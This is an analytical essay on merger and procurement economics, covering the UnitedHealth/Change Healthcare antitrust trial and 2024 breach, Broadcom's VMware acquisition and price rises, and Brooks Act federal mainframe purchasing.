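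Some customers gave Change "secondary-use rights", permission to use their data for purposes other than delivering claims. Change held these rights for about half of the data it carried, or about a quarter of all commercial claims. For the main competitors of UnitedHealth's insurer, the share was between 12% and 21%. Change removed the patients' identities and licensed the data to drug companies and data firms, but not to insurers.

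Claims data with patients' identities removed can still show which insurer handled a claim, a point the U.S. Department of Justice stressed in its written argument after the trial, *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022). The data can also show what the insurer paid and whether it first refused the claim and later accepted it.

UnitedHealth sells insurance through UnitedHealthcare. Its other division, Optum, sells services to the whole health industry, including software and data analysis for UnitedHealthcare's competitors. Change was to become part of Optum.

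### Claims-editing software and new products

The simplest of the government's three objections was about claims-editing software, which checks each claim against an insurer's rules. Change's product, ClaimsXten, had almost 70% of the market, and Optum's had about a quarter. Authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, in this case about 2 × 70 × 25 = 3,500. The government's expert calculated a rise of 3,577, to 8,831.

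UnitedHealth did not dispute these figures, but it agreed to sell ClaimsXten to the private-equity firm TPG for $2.2 billion. The government replied that TPG had no experience in claims editing and that ClaimsXten would be weaker without Change's other products. Nichols found that no customer had ever bought ClaimsXten together with another of Change's products for checking payments. About 375 employees would move with the software, and TPG planned to raise ClaimsXten's research budget from $14 million in 2022 to $30 million in 2026. Nichols included the sale in his order.

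The government also wanted UnitedHealth to prove that the sale would restore all the lost competition. Nichols thought this contradicted the Clayton Act, which forbids only a substantial loss, but he found that UnitedHealth had met the stricter standard anyway. On his reading, a company can answer a merger lawsuit by arranging its own remedy, and the government must then prove that the remedy falls short.

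Another objection was that UnitedHealth would withhold new products from rival insurers. Optum and Change were each designing a system that would apply an insurer's rules earlier in the process so that doctors were paid faster. The government's economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, calculated that UnitedHealth would gain more in insurance by keeping such a system to itself than it would lose in sales to rivals. Nichols answered that neither system was yet a product, and he gave much more weight to executives' testimony that they would never do this.

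Gowrisankaran also conceded at trial that Optum offered other insurers two existing tools that he had said it kept from them. The government's point still had some support. One of the tools helps insurers decide which employers to cover and at what price. By June 2022 UnitedHealthcare was using it in 48 states, and no other insurer was using it.

### The four steps of the data theory

Nichols divided the data theory into four steps and required the government to show that each was likely:

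1. Optum would gain data, and rights to use it, that it did not already have.
2. Optum would have an incentive to share the data, or what it learned from the data, with UnitedHealthcare.
3. Rival insurers would fear this and innovate less.
4. The lost innovation would substantially reduce competition to insure large employers.

A case that depends on several steps all being true is hard to win. If four steps are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. The government tried to reduce the number of steps it had to prove by arguing that rivals' fear of UnitedHealth using their data would be enough to cause harm, because they would cut back even if it never did.

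The economist Benjamin Handel testified that UnitedHealth could use Change's data to learn how rivals approved treatments, set prices, chose doctors for their networks and judged claims. He said it could also learn which employers had healthy staff and compete harder for them. Machine learning or ordinary statistics would suffice, he said, and Change had more than enough data.

The weakness was that Optum already received much of the same kind of information from its own customers, who included about 220 of the country's 230 or so insurers. Handel had not examined that data, so he could not say how much Change would add. But Optum had few rights to reuse what it held, and in its own clearinghouse they covered at most 4.2% of the claims data. Nichols accepted that the purchase would let UnitedHealth do some things it could not do before, and assumed the government had proved the first step.

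### What UnitedHealth's managers wrote

The case for the second step relied largely on internal documents. David Wichmann, UnitedHealth's chief executive when it agreed to the purchase, said in a deposition that Change's data rights were the foundation of the business case. In January 2020 he told a colleague that the deal would be exciting if it came with data rights, and less interesting if Change was "just a commodity exchange".

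That month the consulting firm McKinsey gave UnitedHealth a presentation on the possible purchase. ProPublica reports that McKinsey suggested using Change's claims data to improve the design of UnitedHealthcare's plans. UnitedHealth's deal team repeated the idea in a memo to Wichmann that spring, and added that the data could help track procedure prices and expand underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price). A team member's spreadsheet of possible uses also listed "antitrust concerns". After receiving the memo, Wichmann agreed to open negotiations.

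Nichols found it unsurprising that managers discussed data, since Optum and Change both deal in it. He wrote that the documents did not show an intention to give UnitedHealthcare intelligence about its rivals, and that every executive who testified had denied any such intention. He considered the documents as a group and did not discuss the memo's list of uses.

That list is the best evidence against his conclusion, because an insurer that uses other insurers' claims to redesign its plans is learning from its rivals' data. But the memo listed possibilities rather than decisions, and UnitedHealth never put a value on the data. The government said the company had seen the legal risk early and avoided writing a number down. This is plausible, but the government could explain the missing evidence the same way if nobody had planned to use the data like this.

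### The firewall and the executives' promises

UnitedHealth has had a general policy against passing competitors' information between its businesses since 2007. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, it issued a firewall policy specifically for Change. The policy bars employees of Change and OptumInsight (Optum's data and software unit) from disclosing outside customers' sensitive information to any UnitedHealth business that competes with those customers, or using it for that business's benefit. It also requires that the information be stored separately.

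The U.S. Department of Justice argued that the policy did not cover most of the data in question. Change had obtained most of its data rights from doctors, hospitals and software vendors, who do not compete with UnitedHealthcare. Nichols replied that the policy protects the information of every OptumInsight customer, whatever route the information takes, and that nearly every insurer is a customer.

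The government also objected that UnitedHealth's lawyers could grant exceptions, that the policy did not bind the chief executive, and that the company could rewrite it at any time. Nichols agreed that the company could change the policy but saw no evidence that it would. Customers' contracts also protected them, and many had the right to audit how Optum handled their data.

The court did not order UnitedHealth to keep the firewall, and no outside monitor checks it, whereas Google's data silo is binding and has an independent trustee. Nichols treated the firewall as evidence of UnitedHealth's incentives, reasoning that a company with good commercial reasons to protect its customers' data will keep doing so without an order.

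Executives testified to the same effect. Andrew Witty, who had succeeded Wichmann, said that abusing rivals' data would be "hugely destructive" to UnitedHealth's reputation and finances. Customers outside the group had brought Optum about $63 billion in revenue in the previous year. Nichols found that such abuse would put all of it at risk, because customers think of Optum as one company. His finding that the witnesses were credible carries some weight, since he saw them questioned under oath. But UnitedHealth has to keep the promise after the people who made it have left, and Witty stepped down in May 2025.

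Nichols also wrote that the evidence did not show "a single instance" of a breach, citing executives who said they knew of none. The government had described several in its written argument. UnitedHealth's permission records listed UnitedHealthcare staff with access to outside customers' data. In January 2021 a manager reported that a few staff linked to UnitedHealthcare could see drug claims that Optum's contracts barred them from seeing. In a 2022 case, UnitedHealthcare staff had copied competitors' data into their own tracking system. An internal audit in December 2021 rated data management "Needs Improvement".

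The opinion does not discuss these incidents. Access to the data does not prove that UnitedHealthcare used it to compete, and UnitedHealth's chief privacy officer disputed the government's account of the January 2021 case. The government said its theory did not depend on broken rules. Still, the incidents make the finding of a spotless record hard to accept, and one Optum database of de-identified claims had no access logs before May 2021.

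The trial also did not cover an older case. ProPublica recounts that New York's attorney general found in 2008 that Optum's data business, then named Ingenix, had let insurers, including UnitedHealth, manipulate a database used to set payments for out-of-network treatment. UnitedHealth gave up the database in a settlement. The misconduct was of a different kind and happened under earlier managers, but it is relevant to a defence that relied so much on corporate culture.

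### What rival insurers said

The third step of the government's argument was its weakest. The government called no rival insurer to testify, as a company, that it would innovate less. Employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem who were asked said they expected to keep innovating. A former Cigna employee said Cigna would be more careful about where it put its own claims rules, but she was talking about ClaimsXten, which UnitedHealth was selling.

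This left Gowrisankaran's argument that firms invest less when a competitor can copy the results, a standard argument that is part of the reason patents exist. But Gowrisankaran agreed that insurers would still innovate after the merger, only less, and the government did not show how much less. Nichols called this another failure of proof, though his decision did not depend on it.

The insurers' answers are less informative than Nichols suggested. Insurers don't want to say under oath that their plans will get worse, and an individual employee may not know how much the company will invest in five years. On the other hand, the purchase was announced 19 months before the trial began. If fear alone was enough to change what rivals did, the government might have found a cancelled project or a reduced budget, but it presented none.

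### How much a clean record proves

UnitedHealth Group (2022) argued in its post-trial brief that its past conduct was direct evidence of its incentives. Nichols agreed. He described Optum's existing access to rivals' sensitive data as a possible natural experiment, and there was no proof that Optum had ever used that data to give UnitedHealthcare an advantage.

How much UnitedHealth's past record proves depends on how the purchase changed its incentives. Suppose that using rivals' data would earn the company $10 million a year before the purchase and $100 million after it, and that customers who found out would take away business worth $1 billion in profit. Using the data would then lose money if the chance of discovery were above 1% before the purchase, or above 10% after it. If the true chance is 5%, a company that cares only about profit leaves the data alone before the purchase and uses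 it afterwards, so a prediction based on its clean record would be wrong.

Optum also built its record of restraint when it mostly lacked the right to reuse rivals' data, so the record partly showed that it kept to its contracts. The government claimed that Change's data rights would let UnitedHealth learn from rivals' data without breaking any contract. Nichols called this "misuse" for convenience, which makes it easy to confuse with a breach of contract. Change had never sold claims data to insurers, but unlike UnitedHealth, it did not own an insurer.

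The defence had other strengths. If the business at risk in the example is worth $5 billion in profit instead of $1 billion, a 5% chance of discovery is enough to protect the data even after the purchase. UnitedHealth Group's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022) puts the 2021 earnings of Optum and UnitedHealthcare at $12 billion each, so the company had a great deal to lose. Three of OptumInsight's five largest outside customers were among UnitedHealthcare's biggest competitors, and they bought from Optum knowing who owned it.

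Similar arrangements were common in the industry. CVS owned both the insurer Aetna and a large manager of drug benefits, and Anthem, Humana and other insurers owned shares in Availity, another clearinghouse. If insurers stopped innovating whenever a competitor part-owned a company that handled their data, there should have been signs of it already.

The government answered that rivals would never discover any misuse, and that they already distrusted UnitedHealth so much that it had little trust left to lose. Managers referred to this distrust as the "U-factor". Nichols called it speculation that misuse would cost UnitedHealth almost nothing. His own conclusion also depended on the chance of discovery, but he did not estimate it.

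### What could have met the burden

Handel could have supplied some of the missing evidence by comparing Change's data with what Optum already held and estimating the value of the difference. The government could also have studied earlier purchases of this kind. After UnitedHealth bought Equian, a company that checks claims payments, in 2019, Anthem dropped two of the three products it had been buying from Equian. The government cited this as proof of distrust, but it also helps UnitedHealth's case, because it shows that UnitedHealth loses customers when they distrust it. Figures on how much insurers spent on new products before and after such purchases would have been more useful.

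Other evidence could hardly exist before the merger, because nobody can observe how UnitedHealth uses rights it does not yet have, and well-advised managers do not write down plans that would lose them a lawsuit. A court that insists on real-world proof will therefore find it easiest to stop mergers that resemble earlier harmful ones. This protects companies from lawsuits based on guesswork, but the first harmful merger of a new kind will probably go through.

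UnitedHealth completed the purchase on 3 October 2022, according to *Unit 17 UnitedHealth/Change* (Collins, 2024), a collection of teaching materials from Georgetown's law school. The government appealed that November but dropped the appeal on 20 March 2023 (Law360, *United States of America et al v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated et al*), so no higher court reviewed the lower court's reasoning.

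### The 2024 attack

In February 2024 a criminal group known as BlackCat broke into Change's systems and stole data, and much of the clearinghouse went offline. Witty told Congress that the hackers had used stolen login details on a server without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Doctors could not send claims, check patients' insurance or request approval for treatment. *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025), from the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that this left practices short of cash because they rely on a steady flow of claims to pay staff and suppliers. Some feared they would have to close, and UnitedHealth and the federal agency that runs Medicare both set up financial aid, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

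Most systems were working again by late April 2024, but doctors' practices were still dealing with financial and legal effects in June 2026, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024, with later updates). The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Change Healthcare ups data breach estimate to 190 million people*).

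Change first told the health department that the breach had affected more than 500 people. It raised the number to 100 million, then to 190 million, and in July 2025 to 192.7 million, more than half the US population. A company spokesperson called this last figure final, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*.

The government's data theory was about what UnitedHealth itself would do with the data, so the theft is not evidence for it. Outsiders will find it hard to learn whether UnitedHealthcare has used rivals' claims data since 2022, because the court appointed nobody to check.

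### Whether the competition test covered the risk of failure

The Clayton Act is about lost competition, and Change was already the centre of the system before the purchase. If Nichols had blocked the deal, the same clearinghouse would have carried the same claims under another owner, and hackers could still have attacked it. The government did not claim that the merger would weaken competition between clearinghouses. Nichols cited testimony that this competition was intense, and that the software vendors who send claims for doctors could easily redirect them. In 2024, however, many practices could not switch quickly enough to avoid weeks of missing payments.

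In arguing about data, the government had come close to identifying the risk of a breakdown. It quoted Change's boast that American healthcare "would not work without Change". It also described an insurer that stopped using Change's clearinghouse but still saw more than two-thirds of its former volume pass through it, because doctors and their vendors also choose which clearinghouse to use. The government argued from this that rivals could not keep their data away from UnitedHealth. The same dependence meant that nobody could easily avoid the effects of a breakdown at Change.

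Merger reviewers could consider reliability if clearinghouses competed on it and a merger weakened that competition. They could also object if a buyer planned to move a second clearinghouse's traffic onto the same system, so that one failure would stop both. Neither concern was part of the case against UnitedHealth. Much of the harm from an outage falls on doctors and patients who never chose Change, so even strong competition for its customers would give it too little reason to prevent one. Security standards and a requirement to keep a working connection to a second clearinghouse would address this problem more directly, whoever owned Change.

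## Broadcom's purchase of VMware

In May 2022 the American chipmaker Broadcom agreed to buy the software company VMware for about $61 billion and to take on $8 billion of its debt. VMware's value lay in the banks, telecoms companies and governments that already ran much of their computing on its software and could not easily leave. Data mattered little, unlike in the Fitbit and Change Healthcare cases. The European Commission and the CMA both studied the deal in depth, concerned mainly about a group of hardware components for servers, and cleared it in 2023. Since Broadcom completed the purchase that November, customers have complained mostly about the price and terms of the software.

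### Why VMware's customers rarely left

A program running on its own server rarely uses all of the server's capacity. Virtualisation software divides one server into several "virtual machines", each of which works like a separate computer. A company can then run many programs on one server, keep them apart, and restart them on another server if the hardware fails.

VMware pioneered server virtualisation software. The CMA's final report on the deal, *Anticipated acquisition by Broadcom Inc. of VMware, Inc* (2023), puts VMware's 2021 share of the virtualised processors in companies' own data centres and private clouds at between 40% and 50%, followed by Microsoft's at between 20% and 30%. More than half of the customers who answered the CMA's questions ran at least 95% of their programs on VMware.

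To replace VMware, a customer has to adapt or rebuild its programs, test them, retrain its staff and accept some risk of disruption. Nearly all the customers who gave the CMA an estimate put the cost between $1 million and more than $300 million, and they expected the move to take over a year. Those that had moved programs to another supplier since 2020 had typically moved no more than 5% of them, and none planned to move more. The CMA concluded that rival virtualisation products were only a weak constraint on VMware for programs already running on it. They were probably a stronger constraint for new programs, which customers would not have to migrate.

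### The concern about server cards

Broadcom makes cards that connect servers to networks and storage. Each card needs a driver, a small program that lets VMware's software communicate with it, and VMware certifies the drivers that pass its tests. Customers avoid uncertified drivers because they can cause security problems and VMware does not support them. Both authorities therefore considered whether Broadcom would make VMware work worse with competitors' cards to sell more of its own.

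Suppose the merged firm earns 90 on the VMware software for a server and 10 on a card. If it refuses to certify a rival's card, it gains 10 from each affected customer who buys a Broadcom card instead and loses 90 from each who leaves VMware. Refusal is profitable only if more than 90% of these customers stay. The real margins were also much larger on the software than on the cards. The companies calculated that, for refusal to be profitable, at least 80% to 90% of affected customers would have to stay for Fibre Channel adapters, which link servers to storage networks, and at least 90% to 100% for the other cards. The CMA checked the calculation and found it largely robust.

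Customers gave less clear answers about what they would do. In the CMA's first round of questions, most said they would change their cards. In the second, they were as willing to consider moving programs off VMware as changing cards. A survey commissioned by the companies found that more than half of the organisations would speed up their move away from VMware. The CMA decided that enough customers would leave to make the strategy unprofitable, and it cleared the deal without conditions on 21 August 2023.

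The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion about Fibre Channel adapters, where Broadcom had only one competitor, Marvell. The fullest comparison of the two reviews is Charles River Associates' *Broadcom/VMware* (2025), by economists who had advised VMware. By their account, the Commission thought Broadcom could delay Marvell's certification discreetly, for example by withholding information, so that customers would not blame VMware. Server makers such as Dell would then stop offering Marvell's cards, because they regarded the two brands as interchangeable. Companies buying the servers would accept this, because they could change cards much more easily than virtualisation software. The CMA had considered the same tactic, but thought customers would notice a delay of more than a few months and that a shorter one would hardly affect sales.

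Charles River Associates object that the Commission treated VMware's high margin as a sign that customers would stay, which would mean the calculation could never count in a merger's favour. They also think it is inconsistent to call the cards interchangeable and Broadcom dominant in selling them. Both criticisms are reasonable, though they come from one side of the case.

The CMA also considered whether Broadcom would learn competitors' plans through the certification process, a concern similar to the one about rival insurers' claims in the UnitedHealth case. It found that Broadcom already had much of this information or would get it too late to gain much from copying.

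### The remedy for Marvell

The Commission approved the purchase on 12 July 2023 on conditions that last ten years (Mann, 2023, *Conditional EC clearance for Broadcom VMware deal*). According to the legal blog network LexBlog, Broadcom must give Marvell and any future maker of Fibre Channel adapters the same access to VMware's interfaces, tools and technical support as its own adapter business gets. It must let them reuse and modify the source code of its drivers, and it must keep its adapter team separate from the VMware staff who certify competitors' products. As with Fitbit, the conditions include a trustee and a fast-track procedure for disputes.

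The source code is the strongest part of the remedy because it lets Marvell start from a driver that already works with VMware and rely less on Broadcom's cooperation.

China and South Korea also attached conditions, while the United States cleared the deal without any. China's conditions included a promise not to charge customers more for buying VMware's software and Broadcom's hardware separately.

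### Why neither review covered the price of VMware

Both CMA theories of harm were about hardware. The Commission also considered whether Broadcom would bundle VMware with its own business software, and decided it could not, partly because different departments bought the two kinds of product at different times. Neither authority appears to have assessed whether Broadcom would charge VMware's existing customers more.

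Broadcom did not sell a competing virtualisation product, so the merger did not take away any of the customers' alternatives. VMware already had market power and could have raised its prices under its previous owners.

The CMA's reason for clearing the deal also has little bearing on prices. It found that customers would leave if VMware stopped working with their hardware, but added that they might have less reason to leave if VMware's offer got worse in other ways. A price rise is one of those ways, and Broadcom could lose far more customers before it became unprofitable. In the hardware example, Broadcom loses money if more than 10% of the affected customers leave, because it earns so little on each card. If it raises the software's price by 85% and an extra customer costs almost nothing to serve, it can lose about 46% of its customers before it earns less, since 54% of them paying 185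 bring in about as much as all of them paying 100.

### What Broadcom changed

VMware had sold many customers perpetual licences, which let them pay once, use the software indefinitely and buy support each year. In December 2023, weeks after the purchase closed, Broadcom stopped selling these licences and moved to subscriptions. It also replaced many separate products with a few bundles. The largest combines virtualisation with VMware's storage, networking and management software. The Commission had considered bundling that involved Broadcom's products, but this bundle contained only VMware's.

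There is no reliable public figure for the average price rise. The documented cases come from customers and trade groups in dispute with Broadcom, so they probably overstate it:

| Who reports it | What they report |
|---|---|
| Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency | A price rise of 85% |
| AT&T, in a 2024 lawsuit | A demand to buy "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth" of bundled subscriptions it did not want |
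| CISPE, an association of European cloud providers | Some prices ten times as high, compulsory multi-year contracts, and some old contracts ended at a few weeks' notice |

The figure for Rijkswaterstaat comes from GIXtools' *Dutch court forces Broadcom to support VMware migration*, and AT&T's claim comes from GIXtools' *A timeline of Broadcom/VMware and Siemens licensing dispute*. AT&T settled in November 2024, so no court ruled on its claim. The German trade site it-daily reported CISPE's examples.

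Broadcom denies wrongdoing and says it has simplified its licences and products. In 2023 it told the CMA that it would spend more on research and help customers avoid being locked in to the big cloud companies. Customers who already used most of VMware's products may lose little from a bundle, and the CMA found that a large majority of the customers it asked also used VMware's storage, networking and management software. The bundle is worse for companies that only wanted basic virtualisation.

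Some customers are leaving. The British supermarket chain Tesco plans to move 40,000 servers off VMware, as Hale reported in *Tesco dumps thousands of servers off VMware, blames 'abusive conduct' from Broadcom* (2026). It is also suing for at least £100 million over support for perpetual licences, according to the practitioners' blog Rack2Cloud. But most of the largest customers have stayed. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in June 2025 that about 87% of VMware's 10,000 largest customers had adopted the main bundle. This is closer to the Commission's view that switching costs would keep customers with VMware than to the CMA's expectation that many would leave, although the CMA was considering a different reason for leaving.

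### The new owner in the two-year example

In the earlier example of lock-in, a new owner unexpectedly raised the price from 60 a year to 90, because switching would have cost the buyer 30. VMware's perpetual licences made customers especially confident that prices would stay steady, because they thought they had already paid for the software and would only have to pay for support.

The actual figures imply higher switching costs than the example. An 85% rise takes a price of 60 a year to 111. If a competitor offers the same service at 60, a customer who signs a three-year contract at the new price pays 153 more than it would elsewhere. That makes sense only if moving would cost at least 153, or about two and a half years of the old price. Broadcom loses customers who can move for less, but if it charges everyone similar prices, it can still gain more from those who stay than it loses from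 those who leave.

The example also leaves out the time it takes to move, which is a year or more for a large VMware customer. If the supplier withdraws support during that time, the customer has no working alternative, so the supplier can charge up to the full value of the service, 100 in the example, until the move is finished.

### The Dutch order on exit support

Rijkswaterstaat, which runs the Netherlands' main roads, waterways and flood defences, held perpetual licences and had decided to leave VMware, but needed support while it moved. Broadcom extended support several times, the last time until 23 July 2025, but refused to extend it again or to hand over the source code so that the agency could arrange its own support.

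In June 2025 a judge at the District Court of The Hague ruled that Broadcom was breaching its duty of care towards Rijkswaterstaat. Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* reports that VMware and Broadcom must supply updates, security fixes and technical help for up to two years while the agency moves off VMware. Computer Weekly adds that they must do so at a reasonable cost. If they fail to provide the support, they owe €250,000 a day, up to €25 million, according to Techzine.

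The order removes the supplier's advantage during the move, but the agency still has to pay for the move. The order came from a preliminary proceeding under Dutch private law and covers only one Broadcom customer, whose systems protect the country from flooding. A private company may find it harder to persuade a judge that it needs the same protection.

### The EU investigation and CISPE's court case

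Trade groups complained to the European Commission soon after the purchase closed. By April 2024 the Commission had sent Broadcom questions about its new licence terms, as John (2024) reported for Global Competition Review. On 26 February 2026 the Commission formally requested documents. *Broadcom/VMware*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists allegations of tying products together, abusive prices, limits on interoperability and unfair contract terms. These fall under the ban on abuse of a dominant position, which, unlike merger law, can cover high prices charged by an already dominant firm. Broadcom challenged the request in the EU's General Court because the request covered advice from in-house lawyers that American law keeps confidential. The court refused to suspend the request in August 2026, and the challenge is still pending.

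An investigation of this kind can take years. In July 2026 CISPE and four other business groups asked the Commission to suspend some of Broadcom's practices in the meantime, according to *Five cloud business groups urge EU interim measures against Broadcom* (Foo, 2026). They want a transition period of at least three years, according to *欧洲五大云组织联手 要求欧盟限制博通VMware涨价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. The Commission rarely imposes such interim measures because it must show urgency and a risk of serious, irreparable damage.

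On 24 July 2025, two years after the clearance, CISPE also asked the General Court to annul the merger decision. It could still do so because the Commission had published the official summary only that May. According to a December 2025 Reuters report, CISPE argues that the Commission erred in law by failing to assess the deal's effects on the market for server virtualisation software. CISPE's lawyers at Gide say the Commission had evidence of the danger during its review.

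Broadcom points out that large cloud companies fund CISPE. Microsoft and Amazon, which are associate members, compete with VMware and gain when its customers leave. But most of CISPE's members are smaller European providers, many of which built their services on VMware, and their complaint matches those of customers such as Rijkswaterstaat. CISPE says that only about 20 of the 1,000 or so European operators that used to sell VMware's products still do, according to El Español's *La Justicia europea denuncia la "conducta hostil" de Broadcom* (2026). In autumn 2026 the General Court let the providers supporting the case remain anonymous because of the risk of reprisals. CISPE has also warned that Broadcom is extending VMware's dominance to the software that companies use to run AI, as heise online's *EU-Cloudverband* (2026) reports.

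The court had not ruled on the merger by late 2026. If CISPE wins, the Commission will have to re-examine the deal under current market conditions, three years or more after Broadcom began combining the two businesses.

### What an authority would have needed to predict

To object to the price rises in 2023, an authority would have had to show that VMware was charging less than its customers' switching costs allowed, and that Broadcom would charge more. The CMA already had good evidence of the switching costs. There were also signs of Broadcom's intentions. It told investors in 2022 that it expected VMware to contribute about $8.5 billion a year in operating earnings within three years, up from about $4.7 billion. After buying two other business software companies, CA Technologies and Symantec's corporate security business, it had concentrated on their largest customers. But the earnings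 target did not prove that Broadcom planned to raise prices, because it could also reach the target by cutting costs.

According to heise online, CISPE told the court that Broadcom had an incentive to monetise VMware's existing dominance. If VMware was already dominant, the purchase did not create that dominance, and CISPE has the harder legal task of showing that the purchase strengthened it. CISPE could argue that bundling VMware's products with storage and networking software makes it harder for specialist competitors to win VMware's customers. It could also argue that Broadcom's treatment of cloud providers removed an independent route through which companies could buy VMware's software. Both arguments concern lost competition, but neither covers the simplest complaint, that the same product now costs more.

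There is a good reason for this limit. If a change of owner were enough to justify an objection, authorities would have to judge which buyers were likely to be greedy, and they could object to almost any purchase of an underpriced business. Higher prices also give competitors a better chance to win new customers, which may eventually weaken VMware. But the limit leaves customers who committed themselves under the old owner without protection from merger law when the business is sold.

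A remedy would have been fairly easy to write. The Commission could have required Broadcom to keep supporting existing perpetual licences on their old terms for several years, with a trustee monitoring compliance, much as it required ten years of equal access for Marvell. It would not have needed to forecast how much prices would rise. However, the Commission can impose conditions only where it has first found harm to competition.

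## Government mainframes in the United States and desktop software in Munich

Merger law gave VMware's customers little protection when a new owner raised the price. A large buyer can also try to protect itself by making suppliers compete for each contract or by moving to products that no single company controls. The US government began making suppliers compete for its mainframe computer contracts in 1965. The city of Munich took the second approach in 2004, when it decided to replace Microsoft Windows with the free operating system Linux, but in 2017 it voted to return to Windows. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been moving away from Microsoft since 2024, with better results so far.

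### The Brooks Act

In the 1960s the federal government was the country's most active buyer of computers, and IBM was the dominant supplier. According to Nextgov's *The Brooks Legacy* (2012), many agency officials wanted to buy only from IBM, which would have left other makers little chance to grow. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted an industry of many companies. In October 1965 Congress passed the Brooks Act. It put the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, in charge of federal computer purchases. *Has anything changed now that Brooks Act is defunct?*, a 1996 commentary in Route Fifty, describes the law as apparently aimed at limiting IBM's share.

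*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (Greenstein 1990) describes a typical federal computer purchase. An agency defined its needs, secured the money and negotiated the technical requirements with the manufacturers. The manufacturers then submitted bids, and the lowest bid that met the requirements won. The General Services Administration (GSA) could choose the winner itself, though it usually left small purchases to the agency.

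GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1976 that central buying had brought significant savings, but that agencies still made many purchases from standing price lists without seeking competition. GSA also had too few staff to supervise everything. Where it did supervise, IBM may have faced more obstacles than its rivals. Greenstein cites a 1983 dissertation by Paul Werling, which reported that federal computer staff commonly believed Brooks's committee would delay orders placed with IBM whenever it could.

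### Why programs were costly to move

In the 1970s a program written for one maker's mainframe usually didn't run on another's. An agency that changed makers had to convert or rewrite its programs, and then faced much the same testing and retraining as a company that leaves VMware.

Agencies could face the same problem without changing manufacturers. Many had bought IBM's 1400 series in the early 1960s, and IBM's next family, the 360 and later the 370, could not run the old programs directly. IBM offered software that made a 360 imitate a 1400, but it used the new hardware inefficiently, and government auditors recommended redesigning the programs instead. An office with a 1400 therefore faced a conversion whether it stayed with IBM or left, while an office with a 360 could move to a larger 360 or a 370 and keep its programs.

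By the late 1970s agencies were complaining that GSA ignored conversion costs when it compared bids. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein 1990) reports that GSA had no written policy of doing so, but that many participants believed it did. One reason to ignore the costs was that GSA could not easily tell whether an agency was exaggerating them. In 1980 GAO showed that the costs could be large enough to change which bidder won. GSA then began to have them estimated in advance, and agencies typically added the estimate to the bid of every maker whose machines were incompatible with the old ones.

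Luís Cabral and Greenstein show that the new method can cost the government more, even though it looks obviously right. Suppose one maker can supply a machine for 100 and another for 110, and converting an office's programs costs 30. If the buyer counts conversion costs, an office that already uses the cheaper maker pays almost 140, because switching would cost 110 plus 30. An office that uses the more expensive maker pays almost 130, because switching would cost 100 plus 30. If the buyer ignores conversion costs, the cheaper maker wins every office at just under 110, but offices that used the more expensive maker must also pay 30 for conversion.

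| Office's existing supplier | Total cost if the buyer counts conversion | Total cost if the buyer ignores conversion |
|---|---|---|
| The cheaper maker | 140 | 110 |
| The dearer maker | 130 | 140 |

Ignoring the conversion cost saves 30 at each office in the first row and wastes 10 at each office in the second. In this example, the government saves money overall by ignoring it as long as fewer than three-quarters of its offices use the more expensive maker. The best policy can also be to count part of the cost. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's simulations, half the offices used the more expensive maker, and the government did best by counting about a fifth of the conversion cost.

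The saving depends on the buyer's willingness to switch even when switching is wasteful. If the incumbent knows that the office will give in, it has no reason to bid low. GSA could credibly threaten to switch because it chose the winner and did not have to live with the conversion. This also explains the complaints, since the offices in the second row went through the conversion while others got the savings.

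The model treats the machines as identical, assumes that everyone knows all the costs, and covers a single purchase. The merit of the old policy depended on whether dominant suppliers such as IBM and Univac could build machines more cheaply than newcomers. Cabral and Greenstein found no discussion of that question in the records of the debate.

### What Greenstein measured

Greenstein tried to measure how much an existing supplier gained from its position. The figures below come from the 1990 working paper. The final version, Greenstein (1993) in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, has the same main conclusions.

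He used the government's yearly inventories of its computers and counted a machine as a purchase if it appeared at an office in one year's list but not in the previous one. He kept only general-purpose mainframes of kinds that private companies also bought, and only offices that had machines from a single maker or none. The main sample has 559 purchases between 1972 and 1983 from five makers: Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Sperry-Univac.

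By a simple count, IBM kept a smaller share of its federal customers than some rivals did. Among offices with one supplier, 56% of those with IBM machines bought IBM again, compared with 73% for Univac and 84% for Honeywell. In surveys of private companies from the same period, about 90% of IBM's customers stayed. These figures fitted the suspicion that federal buying rules were biased against IBM.

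The count does not allow for differences between offices, so Greenstein estimated a multinomial logit model. It gives each maker *j* a score *u* for each purchase. The score depends on whether the office already has that maker's machines, how many and how old they are, and on features of the buyer, such as the size of the system it wants and whether it belongs to the Army or the Navy. The probability that maker *j* wins is

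P(*j*) = exp(*u*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all five makers. If the scores are equal, each maker has a 20% chance.

The estimates can be turned into probabilities for a small office whose newest machine is two and a half years old, if the five makers are otherwise equally attractive to it:

| What the office already has | Chance that the same maker wins again |
|---|---|
| A machine from a maker other than IBM | about 73% |
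| An IBM 360 or 370 | about 67% |
| Only older IBM machines | about 16% |

IBM customers with a compatible upgrade path were nearly as loyal as other makers' customers, but those without one behaved as if they had never been IBM customers. Greenstein concluded that most of IBM's apparent disadvantage came from the break in its own product line, and that federal oversight had hurt IBM less than people thought.

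### Lock-in or preference

An office may buy from the same maker again because switching is expensive or because that maker's machines suit it best. Both lead to repeat purchases, and Greenstein accepts that no statistical method can fully separate them. The model controls for features of the buyer, which accounts for some preferences, such as any tendency among Air Force offices to avoid IBM, but not all of them.

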